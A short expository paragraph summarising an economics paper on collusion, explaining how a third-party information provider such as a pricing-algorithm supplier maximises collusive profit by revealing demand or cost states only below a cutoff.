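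An intermediary can disclose information more selectively than a shared calculator. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) studies firms that learn about demand or costs from a third party, such as the supplier of a pricing algorithm. Collusive profit is highest under "upper censorship", where the third party reveals the exact state if it is below a cutoff, and otherwise reveals only that it is above the cutoff. When the state is demand, this keeps firms from learning when undercutting would be most profitable. They charge the same price in all states above the cutoff, and in some of them that price is higher than a monopolist would choose.
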